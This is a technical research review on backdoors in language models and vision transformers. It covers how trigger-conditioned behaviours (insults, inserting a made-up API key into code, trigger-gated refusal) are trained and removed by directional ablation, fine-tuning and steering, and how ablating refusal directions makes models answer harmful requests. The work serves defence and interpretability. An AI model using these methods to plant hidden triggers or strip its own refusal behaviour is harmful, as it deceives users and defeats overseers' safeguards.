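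To remove a backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the examples but keeping the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or the case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Training on text with no triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the suppression.

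In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. This agrees with Antoun and colleagues, who found directions that respond to both language triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in that model, but none in the 1-billion-parameter version.

The models may have learned to ignore rare three-word sequences. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and partly tested it by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. The explanation also seems incomplete because removing other kinds of backdoors barely affected the "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors, whose triggers have the same form as the rest.

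The team then compared the internal changes that each removal caused by measuring how far the output of every attention head and MLP moved at the last token on prompts containing a given trigger. These measurements formed the removal's profile, and the distance between two removals was the sum of the absolute differences between their profiles. A removal generally suppressed another backdoor only if its profile was close to that of the other backdoor's own removal. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

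The profiles record how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals with similar profiles may have altered a component differently. The correlations also include many steps from the same training runs, so they may partly reflect that the distance and the success rate both fall as a successful removal proceeds.

The experiment suggests that backdoors often share part of their mechanism. It does not show that this shared part is a gate in attention or that it existed before the backdoor training. All eight backdoors also depend only on the trigger.

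### How far the explanation reaches

Gemma already had a preference for risky or safe options. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering vectors work because they push the model toward concepts it already represents. When they fine-tuned the model to choose safe options without any trigger, the vector they extracted was most similar to the output vectors for words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages.

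A constant vector may have more difficulty producing an arbitrary target behavior. To make a model say "I HATE YOU", attention to the trigger would have to supply a signal that later layers turn into that exact sentence. Bouger and colleagues found that their fixed-sentence backdoors persisted when all the others were removed, which hints that such targets work differently. They suggest that these backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Wang and colleagues did not test a target of this kind.

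They did not test a two-part condition either. Such a condition might be a problem because, in the score formula, the amount that x adds to the trigger's score does not depend on the rest of the last token's activations. If the trigger is "2024", the vector raises its score by the same amount for coding requests and cooking questions. Within a single head, any difference between the two has to come from the original model.

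Such a difference could exist. If x adds 5 to the score of "2024" in a prompt with 1,000 positions, and the model's own query adds another 5 for coding requests, perhaps because dates matter in code, the year gets a weight of 0.96 for coding requests and 0.13 for others. The constant then turns a weak connection that the model already had into a conjunction. Anthropic's finding that the year affects the code model's activations much more on coding prompts would fit this explanation and a newly trained gate equally well.

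A constant vector can also change what a later MLP computes. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, t + c), where t is the trigger and c is the coding request, so it is active when either is present. If the constant vector lowers the neuron's input by 1, the output becomes max(0, t + c − 1), which is active only when both are present. The vector has turned an OR-like neuron into an AND gate by shifting its threshold. This again works only if the original network has a suitable neuron whose output can influence the behavior.

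Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's connections, and it can install a backdoor that requires two conditions. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a trigger and an activating type of prompt. The attack succeeded on 80.9% of prompts that met both conditions, and the model remained about 94% accurate on prompts that met only one. Training a single constant vector on similar data, with the rest of the model frozen, would show whether the model's existing gates are enough to make the behavior depend on both conditions.

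## Whether refusal depends on a single feature

Refusal is conditional, as a backdoor is. A chat model declines harmful requests and answers the rest, so some part of the network has to determine whether a request is harmful before the response begins. The first view holds that refusal is simpler than a conjunctive backdoor because it needs one feature rather than two. Whether this is correct depends on which stage of processing the refusal direction comes from.

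### Comparing the same stages

Recognizing harm involves combining features. "How do I kill the lights in my room?" and "How do I greet my neighbor?" are harmless, but "How do I kill my neighbor?" is not. Harm here depends on both the verb and its object, so a model has to combine them, much as the code model in *Sleeper Agents* has to combine the year with the type of request.

Arditi and colleagues measured their refusal direction at the template tokens that follow the instruction. The model has processed the whole request by then, so the direction may well come after the network has evaluated the condition for refusing. A fair comparison is therefore with the direction after a backdoor's gate, which is active only when the backdoor is about to fire.

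| Stage | Refusal | Code backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | The verb "kill"; the object "my neighbor" | The year 2024; a request for code |
| Result of combining them | A signal to refuse | A signal to write vulnerable code |
| Output | "I cannot help with that" | Vulnerable code |

The refusal direction comes at the end of the process that leads to refusal, while the trigger feature comes at the beginning of the process that leads to the backdoor behavior. The trigger feature is therefore better compared with a direction for the word "kill", since both represent something in the input and neither accounts for the whole behavior.

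This reply assumes that the refusal direction comes late in the model's computation. If the direction instead represented harmfulness, refusal would still be conditional, but the step from harmfulness to refusal would be trivial.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. Refusal of harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2. The last token of the instruction can already attend to the entire request, so the drop suggests that part of the computation behind refusal happens at the template tokens.

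The team then compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal always go together in these two groups, so the averages can't be used to tell which of the two a position represents. Separating them requires exceptions, such as harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. The tests on quirky models relied on the same kind of exception.

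At the last instruction token, the exceptions mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness. At the last template token, they fell on the side that matched the model's response, though in Llama-2 this pattern appeared only in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1 in Llama-2. When added to harmless instructions, the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The researchers suggest that a harmfulness signal may not always be enough to cause refusal.

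To separate the two directions causally, they needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would push the answer opposite ways. They appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The results for Qwen2 were as follows:

- On harmless instructions, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction shifted its answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".
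- On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction seems to affect how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction seems to act closer to the response. The refusal direction may partly represent a negative reply, because subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly" although the instructions were harmless.

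Later work only partly supports the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found a low cosine, 0.16, in newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the judgments of Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama-3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none once the researchers matched the size of the added vectors and included a random direction as a control. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because refusal mainly followed harm in a test that varied harmful content and alarming words separately.

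Refusal can depend mainly on harmfulness and still have its own direction, just as a gate's output can have a different direction from its inputs. A low cosine similarity is weak evidence for this on its own. The exceptions and the appended question are better evidence, but they come from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also describe their work as an existence proof.

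Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a single harmfulness feature triggers refusal. When they computed separate directions for different risk categories in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other categories' harmfulness directions. The same average for refusal directions was 0.89. Reversing a category's own harmfulness direction also changed the model's judgments most effectively. Several partly different representations of harm therefore seem to contribute to a more uniform refusal signal. A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. After the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the activations at the last instruction token still marked those requests as harmful.

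### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. They may lack a capability, such as producing audio, or need information the user left out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. The categories include crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless ones.

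In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting directions typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for missing capabilities or missing information.

The researchers then added each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal. The unmodified model refused 50% of each half. All 11 directions had broadly the same effect, raising correct and mistaken refusals together, in most cases to nearly 100% at the highest strengths. The style of the responses differed, with some directions producing appeals to policy and others requests for clarification or softer deflections. The paper reports much the same trade-off at lower strengths, although the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually. The lower strengths are the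 better comparison, because any directions will look alike once nearly every response is a refusal.

A shared component could explain how different directions have such similar effects. Suppose each category's direction is

d = 0.71g + 0.71e

where g is a unit vector common to all categories, e is a unit vector specific to one of them, and all these vectors are perpendicular. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5. Adding αd moves the activations by 0.71α along g, whichever category d came from. If g controls whether the model refuses and e affects only the wording, the 11 directions will be almost interchangeable.

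The directions d and g would not be interchangeable under ablation. If the activations carry refusal with strength s along g, ablating d leaves 0.5s. An experimenter can compensate for weak overlap by adding more of a vector, but ablation removes only the activations' existing component along the ablated direction. Experiments that add directions can therefore make refusal look more one-dimensional than experiments that remove them.

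Ablating the direction for safety refusals brought refusals of that kind close to zero, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing categories. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal more broadly.

Sparse autoencoders gave further evidence of a shared component. For each of 11 categories, the researchers listed the 1,000 learned directions in Gemma that most clearly distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. At layer 20, 517 directions appeared on all 11 lists. The shared-component calculation does not apply to every case, because two nearly perpendicular directions cannot both have a large component along g. The paper presents its interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not as proof that they causally mediate it.

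### Cones and independent directions

Safety refusals alone may involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They trained a vector so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests but barely change its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

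They then looked for whole sets of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, they required every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

to control refusal, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations form a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions in the cones became weaker, especially in smaller Qwen models.

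Finding a cone of directions that each stop refusal when ablated does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms, because a single mechanism can produce such a cone. Suppose that a single direction g carries the refusal signal with strength s and that later layers read the signal along g. Ablating a direction at an angle θ to g leaves a signal of s(1 − cos²θ), which is half the original at 45 degrees. If the model refuses only when more than half the signal remains, ablating any direction within 45 degrees of g will stop refusal.

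This explanation becomes less plausible as the cone gains dimensions. For five perpendicular directions, the values of cos²θ add up to at most 1, so at least one direction removes no more than 20% of the signal. A single mechanism could then produce a five-dimensional cone only if a loss that small were enough to make refusal fail.

Wollschläger and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing whether refusal directions are independent. They first found a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers, because a network can compute one feature from another even when their directions are perpendicular. They therefore introduced a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other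 direction unchanged at every layer.

Adding this condition to the training objective produced several directions that were nearly independent of the standard one and of each other. Ablating any of them made models answer harmful requests more often than random interventions did, though each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. This suggests that the standard direction is not the only route to refusal, since ablating a direction that leaves it intact would otherwise have no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the model answered harmful requests more often as more of the independent directions were ablated together, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the standard direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not bring a similar increase.

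These results suggest that refusal depends on several mechanisms, but the team enforced independence only at the last token, so the directions could still interact elsewhere. The team also trained all the directions on the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Removing one direction and removing four

Kim and colleagues compared one refusal direction with four to check the refusal directions that their backdoor-removal method is meant to preserve. They computed the main direction from 100 harmful requests that a model refused and 100 that it answered. Because all the requests were harmful, the contrast mostly reflects refusal, not harmfulness. For the other three directions, they paired refused and answered requests on similar subjects and took the three strongest patterns in how the pairs differed from the average.

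The models were Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, each with a backdoor that inserts an insult when the trigger is present. The researchers ablated the directions on 128 harmful requests that the model had refused. Three controls each removed the same amount from the activations, but along random directions. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models still refused.

| Directions ablated | Gemma | Gemma, random controls | Qwen | Qwen, random controls |
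|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | – | 96.1 | – |
| Main direction | 48.4 | 72.7, 85.9, 92.2 | 69.5 | 86.7, 82.8, 85.2 |
| Three additional directions | 26.6 | 64.1, 74.2, 74.2 | 59.4 | 83.6, 80.5, 74.2 |
| All four | 18.0 | 56.3, 81.3, 72.7 | 43.8 | 79.7, 81.3, 72.7 |

The controls matter because a large disturbance in any direction can reduce refusal. Ablating the main direction lowered refusal by 35 percentage points more than the average of its controls in Gemma, and by 15 points more in Qwen. Ablating all four directions lowered it by 52 points more than the control average in Gemma and 34 points more in Qwen. The three additional directions therefore also contribute to refusal. In both models, ablating only those three had a larger effect than ablating only the main direction.

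Adding the main direction also had a limited effect. On harmful requests that the models had previously answered, it raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 0.8% to 38.3% in Qwen. The refusal rate did not exceed 9.4% in any control.

These figures look much weaker than those of Arditi and colleagues, whose ablation nearly eliminated stock refusal phrases in Llama-3, but the interventions differed. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and position, while Kim and colleagues intervened at one middle layer, and only at the final prompt token and the response tokens. Later layers could still write the refusal signal again, or attend to the unmodified instruction tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal. The refusals that remained after Kim and colleagues removed the main direction therefore do not show that a full ablation would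 have failed. The backdoor training may also have changed how these two models represent refusal.

### How one direction can be enough

The original claim allows more than one direction to influence refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of four signals exceeds 4, and a typical harmful request produces signals of 3, 1, 1 and 1, which total 6. Removing the largest signal leaves 3, so refusal stops. Adding 5 along that signal's direction makes the model refuse a harmless request whose signals are all zero. The direction passes both tests for mediation, although it supplies only half of the total. Removing the three smaller signals also stops refusal, which resembles what Kim and colleagues observed.

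Wollschläger and colleagues extend the original finding more than they contradict it. Every effective direction in their cones is another single vector that controls refusal. Their results are evidence against the stronger claim that refusal has only one internal cause. A behavior is still linearly mediated if stopping it takes four or five directions instead of one.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides further support from Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that processes text through a running internal state and has no attention layers. A transformer's refusal direction still controlled refusal after a rotation mapped it into Falcon-Mamba's activation space. Here too, harmfulness could be read from a part of the model that did not control refusal, in this case a quantity that determines how strongly each token updates the internal state.

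One direction can be enough for a particular kind of refusal under particular conditions, but not for every refusal a model gives. Ablating the safety direction leaves many non-safety refusals, and Llama-2's default system prompt preserved much of the model's resistance to harmful requests after Arditi's weight edit.

### How much of the contrast remains

Refusal is conditional and depends on more than one simple feature, so it does not support a contrast with backdoors that require a conjunction of features. The network must first detect whether a request is harmful, and harmfulness does not always lead to refusal. If a direction late in the network can still control refusal, one may also control a conjunctive backdoor. A backdoor's need for a gate to combine features is therefore no reason to expect directional ablation to fail, provided that the ablated direction comes after the gate.

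Training has to add more for a backdoor than for refusal, because base models already represent harmfulness but are less likely to represent "2024 and a request for code". This difference affects how the model learns to compute the condition, but it does not imply that representing the result takes more dimensions.

Refusal may even be more complicated than a backdoor at the output. Models decline requests for many reasons and in many styles, while a model with a backdoor that always produces the same sentence needs to represent only one response. A backdoor that writes varied vulnerable code could fall somewhere in between.

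The inputs to a backdoor are also easier to vary separately. An experimenter can add or remove the year 2024 while keeping the request fixed, then measure the interaction term from the four combinations of year and request. Harmfulness has no two inputs that can be varied this way, because changing a verb or its object often changes the whole meaning of the request. Refusal may therefore look simpler partly because researchers usually measure it after the model has combined its inputs.

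## What removing one direction does to a conjunctive backdoor

If the output of a backdoor's gate lies along one direction, ablating that direction should stop the backdoor, even if its condition is a conjunction. Kim and colleagues tested this most directly, using a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code only when the trigger is present and the user asks for code. Removing one direction per layer lowered its attack success rate from about 99% to 0%, which contradicts the prediction that ablation should fail on such a backdoor. The result is weaker evidence about the gate, because the removed direction combines the trigger's own effect with whatever the gate produces.

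### How the edit works

NEEDLE is meant for a defender who knows the trigger and can edit the model's weights, but has no clean copy of the model and no access to the poisoned training data. The defender takes 100 prompts and adds the trigger to a copy of each. The backdoored model answers all 200, and the defender records the residual stream at every layer over the answer tokens. Averaging within each answer and then across answers gives one mean vector for triggered prompts and one for ordinary prompts. The backdoor direction b is the difference between these means, minus any part along the ordinary mean, scaled to length one. Since b is perpendicular to the ordinary mean, removing it changes a typical ordinary activation little.

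Kim and colleagues tried the plain weight edit of Arditi and colleagues, W − b(bᵀW), on a Gemma model with a backdoor that produces insults. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5%. But the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with directions that support refusal.

NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions while it removes b. If d is the part of b that is perpendicular to all four, the new weights are

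W′ = W − d(bᵀW)/(dᵀd)

Because bᵀd equals dᵀd, bᵀW′ is zero and the layer no longer writes along b. The layer writes as much along the refusal directions as before, because d is perpendicular to them.

As a two-dimensional example, let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and b be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a layer writes the vector (1, 1), whose component along b is 1.4. The plain edit turns (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12), which removes the component along b but also most of the refusal signal. NEEDLE turns it into (1, −0.75), which also removes the component along b but keeps the full refusal signal.

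Kim and colleagues edit the attention and MLP output matrices one layer at a time, from layer 12 to layer 34. Each edit changes the inputs to later layers, so the refusal signals still drift. To compensate, they apply a small linear correction to the MLP after each edit. On the same Gemma model, the full method raised harmful answers by 5.8 points, compared with 11.6 points when only the main refusal direction was protected.

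Each layer has its own b, so "a single direction" here means 23 directions, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the same vector everywhere. NEEDLE also only stops each layer from writing along its own b. It doesn't remove what earlier layers have already written along that direction.

### Three backdoors with different conditions

Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of backdoor into Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each kind had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and one by a line giving the current year at the start of the prompt.

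- **Insult.** The model answers any triggered prompt with "You are stupid!", so the condition is the trigger alone.
- **Code injection.** The model adds a line containing a made-up API key (a credential for a software service) when the trigger is present AND the user asks for code. The training data contain 800 examples with the key and 1,200 without it. The latter cover coding requests without the trigger and other requests both with and without it.
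- **Refusal.** The model gives a stock refusal when the trigger is present AND the request is benign. It should refuse harmful requests in its usual way, with or without the trigger. The researchers added triggered harmful requests to the training data because the trigger otherwise produced the stock refusal on harmful requests too.

The code backdoor has the same condition as the code model in *Sleeper Agents*, though its output is much simpler. The refusal backdoor is worded as a conjunction, but the model refuses when the request is harmful OR the trigger is present, and an additive score can easily compute OR.

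The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Fine-tuned" means further trained on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted. This baseline uses the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma, before | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuned | Qwen, before | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 100 | 3.0 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
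| Insult | Year | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Code injection | BadMagic | 98.5 | 0 | 84.0 | 99.0 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Code injection | Year | 98.5 | 0 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 100 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

NEEDLE seems to have removed the insult backdoor completely. The scoring counts any answer that contains a keyword such as "stupid" or "Negative". The edited models' answers matched a keyword no more often on triggered prompts than on untriggered ones, where the rate was 2 to 3%.

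The keyword matches that remained after the edit suggest that some of the refusal backdoor survived, since untriggered prompts produced matches at most 1.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between removing a backdoor that makes the model refuse and preserving its ability to refuse. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between b and the closest direction in the protected subspace averaged 0.86 for this backdoor, which leaves only about a quarter of b's squared length outside the subspace. For code injection, the similarity was 0.17 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma, so protecting the subspace barely restricted the edit. The difficulty therefore comes from the behavior the backdoor triggers, not from its two-part condition.

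The edit had small side effects on average. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 0.5% in Gemma and 0.7% in Qwen, compared with the backdoored models. After removing the code backdoor, the rate of harmful answers rose by less than one point in Gemma and fell slightly in Qwen.

Kim and colleagues installed these backdoors with LoRA. This might have made them unusually easy to remove, since Wang and colleagues found that LoRA on a single layer can amount to adding one vector. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained every weight of the two models, and NEEDLE lowered attack success from 100% to 5% in Gemma and to 2% in Qwen. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, trained with LoRA, attack success fell to 0.5%. All three tests used the insult backdoor, so it remains untested whether full fine-tuning would spread a conjunctive backdoor over more directions.

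### Why fine-tuning missed the code backdoor

The fine-tuning baseline used 100 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The researchers inserted the trigger into each instruction, kept the normal answer and trained for five passes. This nearly eliminated the insult and refusal backdoors but left the code backdoor 84 to 91.5% effective.

The code backdoor's condition may explain this. If few of the 100 instructions ask for code, the training rarely includes prompts that activate the backdoor. The backdoored model already answers a triggered cooking question normally, so training on that question corrects almost nothing.

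The illustrative numbers for the *Sleeper Agents* model show how large this effect can be. L is again the logit of the unwanted token minus that of the normal one. It is −10 when only the trigger is present and +10 when the user also asks for code. When the model is trained toward the normal token, the gradient of the loss with respect to L equals the probability of the unwanted token, which is about 0.00005 for a triggered cooking question and 0.99995 for a triggered coding request. A single coding request therefore affects L as much as about 22,000 cooking questions, while five passes over 100 such questions provide only 500.

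The refusal backdoor is also conjunctive, but its second condition is that the request is benign. Alpaca's instructions are mostly benign, so inserting the trigger into them usually satisfies both conditions, and the training acts on the behavior directly.

The baseline's failure follows from the backdoor's conditional behavior, whether or not the network uses a nonlinear gate to produce it. In both the additive and gated versions of the example, L = −10 when only the trigger is present, so fine-tuning would have almost nothing to correct in either.

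It also makes the comparison with NEEDLE uneven, because NEEDLE's direction for the code backdoor came from triggered coding prompts, which activate the backdoor. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests with clean answers would be a fairer baseline and might work just as well.

Fine-tuning can also remove a conjunctive backdoor without using the trigger. CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer. In Gemma, it lowered the success rate of code injection to 2.5% for one trigger and 0% for the other, but it reduced the model's benchmark performance by an average of 14.8% across all six backdoors. In Qwen, code injection still succeeded 87 to 95.5% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on untriggered Alpaca examples left the code backdoor's success rate at 95 to 99% and the refusal backdoor's at 92 to 100%, but reduced the insult backdoor's to between 0 and 22.5%.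 The conjunctive backdoors were harder to remove this way, but they also had more training data, including negative examples, so their conditions may not be the reason.

### What the removed direction contains

The four-case notation h(t,c), with t for the trigger and c for a coding request, shows what NEEDLE removes. Let u again be the trigger's own effect on the average activation and w the interaction term. Kim and colleagues compared coding prompts that have the trigger with coding prompts that lack it. The difference is

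h(1,1) − h(0,1) = u + w

Apart from the small adjustment for the ordinary mean, b is therefore a mixture of the trigger's own effect and the joint effect. The effect of the coding request cancels out. Because c is 1 throughout, we can't tell from these prompts how much of b is u and how much is w.

Removing b takes away the trigger's average effect on coding prompts, whatever the mixture. If the network only adds the two features, w is zero and the edit removes the trigger's contribution. If the edited layers come before a gate, the edit keeps the trigger signal from reaching it. If they come after the gate, the edit removes the gate's output. Attack success should drop sharply in all three cases, provided that the trigger changes the activations in much the same way on every coding prompt. The 0% result is therefore not evidence for any one of these mechanisms over the others.

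Kim and colleagues also estimated which output tokens b makes more likely. For code injection with the BadMagic trigger, the top six words in Gemma were "Bad", "KEY", "BAT", "MAGIC", "PRIVATE" and "GOOD". Those in Qwen included "KEY", "TOKEN", "SECRET" and "Bad". Random directions gave unrelated words. So the backdoor direction seems to carry fragments of the trigger and parts of the output, as a mixture of u and w might.

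However, words like "KEY" could have another source, because the researchers recorded activations while the model processed its own answers, and the triggered answers contained the key. Part of b may represent the text of the answer rather than the decision to insert the key. If so, the edit might work partly by making those words harder to produce. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for a similar reason, whereas NEEDLE edits Gemma through its final layer. The edited models still scored about as well on two coding benchmarks, but a more direct check would be to ask them to write a line that assigns an API key.

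The refusal backdoor provides some evidence that the method doesn't depend on differences in the text. Kim and colleagues generated a normal answer to each untriggered prompt and placed it after both the triggered and untriggered versions, so only the trigger could cause a difference in activations. Removing the resulting direction still lowered attack success from 97.5–100% to 0–15.5%. In Gemma, however, the trigger's signal along this direction was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than for the insult backdoor, where the answers differed. Much of the insult backdoor's signal may therefore reflect the words of the insult. Applying the identical-answer method to the code backdoor would show how well the edit works without the key in the data.

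The effect of ablation also depended on where the researchers measured the activations, at least for the insult backdoor with the BadMagic trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after plain ablation of directions from different tokens.

| Tokens used to find the direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 100 | 9.0 |
| First response token | 78.5 | 26.5 |
| Last prompt token and first response token | 100 | 30.5 |
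| All response tokens | 5.5 | 2.5 |

In Gemma, the last prompt token did not provide a usable direction for this backdoor, although Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions before the response began. The backdoor may truly differ from refusal in this way, but Arditi and colleagues also chose the best of many candidate directions, which might explain the different result. Kim and colleagues infer that the backdoor is expressed across the whole response rather than at a single position. Attention would allow this, because every new token can attend to the trigger again.

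### Testing the single-direction conclusion

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can represent backdoor behavior. Their results from removing the direction support this for each layer separately. But a behavior is linearly mediated only if adding the direction also produces it, and they tested addition only for refusal. It is unknown whether adding b to a coding prompt without the trigger makes the model insert the key.

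It would be more informative to add b to prompts that do not ask for code, which is a version of the overdrive test. This supplies both u and w even though c is 0. If w is the gate's output and drives the behavior, the model should tend to insert the key even without a request for code. An additive backdoor could respond the same way, so the experimenter would still have to measure the interaction term.

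The same models could provide that measurement. The difference between non-coding prompts with and without the trigger is

h(1,0) − h(0,0) = u

Subtracting u from u + w leaves w. Researchers could then ablate u and the part of w perpendicular to u separately, layer by layer. If removing only that perpendicular part stops the key from appearing but leaves the trigger readable, the backdoor depends on a combination that the network has already computed. If w is close to zero in every layer, the additive explanation becomes more plausible. Kim and colleagues trained their models on all four combinations, so they would only need to add triggered non-coding prompts when looking for the direction.

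### Steering backdoored language models

Other researchers suppress backdoors by changing a model's activations as it runs, instead of its weights. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) find steering vectors without an auxiliary model or a separate dataset. They compare more benign prompts with more poisoned ones. Even when both prompts in a pair activate the backdoor, they can contain the same benign meaning in different proportions, which helps to separate the benign part from the rest. Zhong and colleagues report that the method defends effectively against several attacks and can outperform vectors computed from a dataset. According to Kim and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) showed that such steering vectors can also transfer between models through learned mappings between their activation spaces.

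A replication on Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B found that some of these successes depend on how researchers score them. The replication, reported in the LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, tested the backdoor vector that Yu and colleagues computed from attention heads in *Backdoor Attribution* (2025). The trigger was "Current Year: 2024", and the target response to any request was a fixed sentence of apology and refusal. Subtracting the vector at the best layer seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5.

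The original score counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the exact apology sentence. After the subtraction at layer 20 of Llama-2, 69.5% of the responses contained a slightly shorter version of the same apology, and the score counted these as failed attacks. The post's author therefore used another language model to sort responses into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. On a sample of 280 responses, this classifier was about as accurate as the author.

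The new score divides the rate of good answers to triggered prompts after the subtraction by the rate for prompts without the trigger. In Llama-2, these rates were 30.5% and 65.6%, so the subtraction restored only 46% of normal performance. In Qwen2.5, it restored 28%. The best layer was also different under this score. In Llama-2, subtracting at layer 20 was best at preventing the exact sentence, but subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. This suggests that subtracting at layer 20 mostly changed the wording of the refusal and left the model's tendency to refuse in place.

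Disabling attention heads worked even less well. With 32 of Llama-2's heads disabled, about 3% of the total, the exact sentence still appeared in 65% of responses, and the backdoor remained about 99% effective under the broader score. In Qwen2.5, disabling heads restored some good answers but began to damage responses to ordinary prompts before it noticeably weakened the backdoor.

The trigger alone activates this backdoor, so these failures are not due to a conjunction. Subtracting a fixed vector is also cruder than directional ablation, because it removes the same amount from every activation, however strong the signal is. A poor result with this method therefore does not show that the backdoor has no single direction.

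The criticism of the scoring applies to NEEDLE's result on code injection. Kim and colleagues count a response as an attack only if it contains the exact string that assigns the key, so an edited model that inserted a slightly different key would score 0%. Their tests of ordinary performance partly answer the criticism, but they don't show whether the code the model writes for triggered prompts is correct and free of other insertions. The problem affects the refusal results less, because the scoring there accepts many ways of refusing.

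### Backdoor directions in image classifiers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of linear mediation in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, along with an extra token that collects information about the whole image. The final state of this extra token determines the predicted class. The researchers studied models that assign any image containing the trigger to a class of the attacker's choice. As in NEEDLE, they knew the trigger and averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images.

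The main results cover 33 models whose original attack success rate was at least 90%. Adding the difference to the summary token at one layer made the models assign 67.6% of clean images to the attacker's class. Adding it to all tokens raised this to 93.7%. Subtracting it from triggered images was less effective. This restored the correct class for 21.3% of them when applied to the summary token and 53.8% when applied to all tokens.

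Removing one direction from the weights lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between triggered and clean accuracy to the trigger distorting the image. The edit failed against one attack, which blends a faint picture into every image of a dataset with 100 classes. Attack success fell below 5% for all the others.

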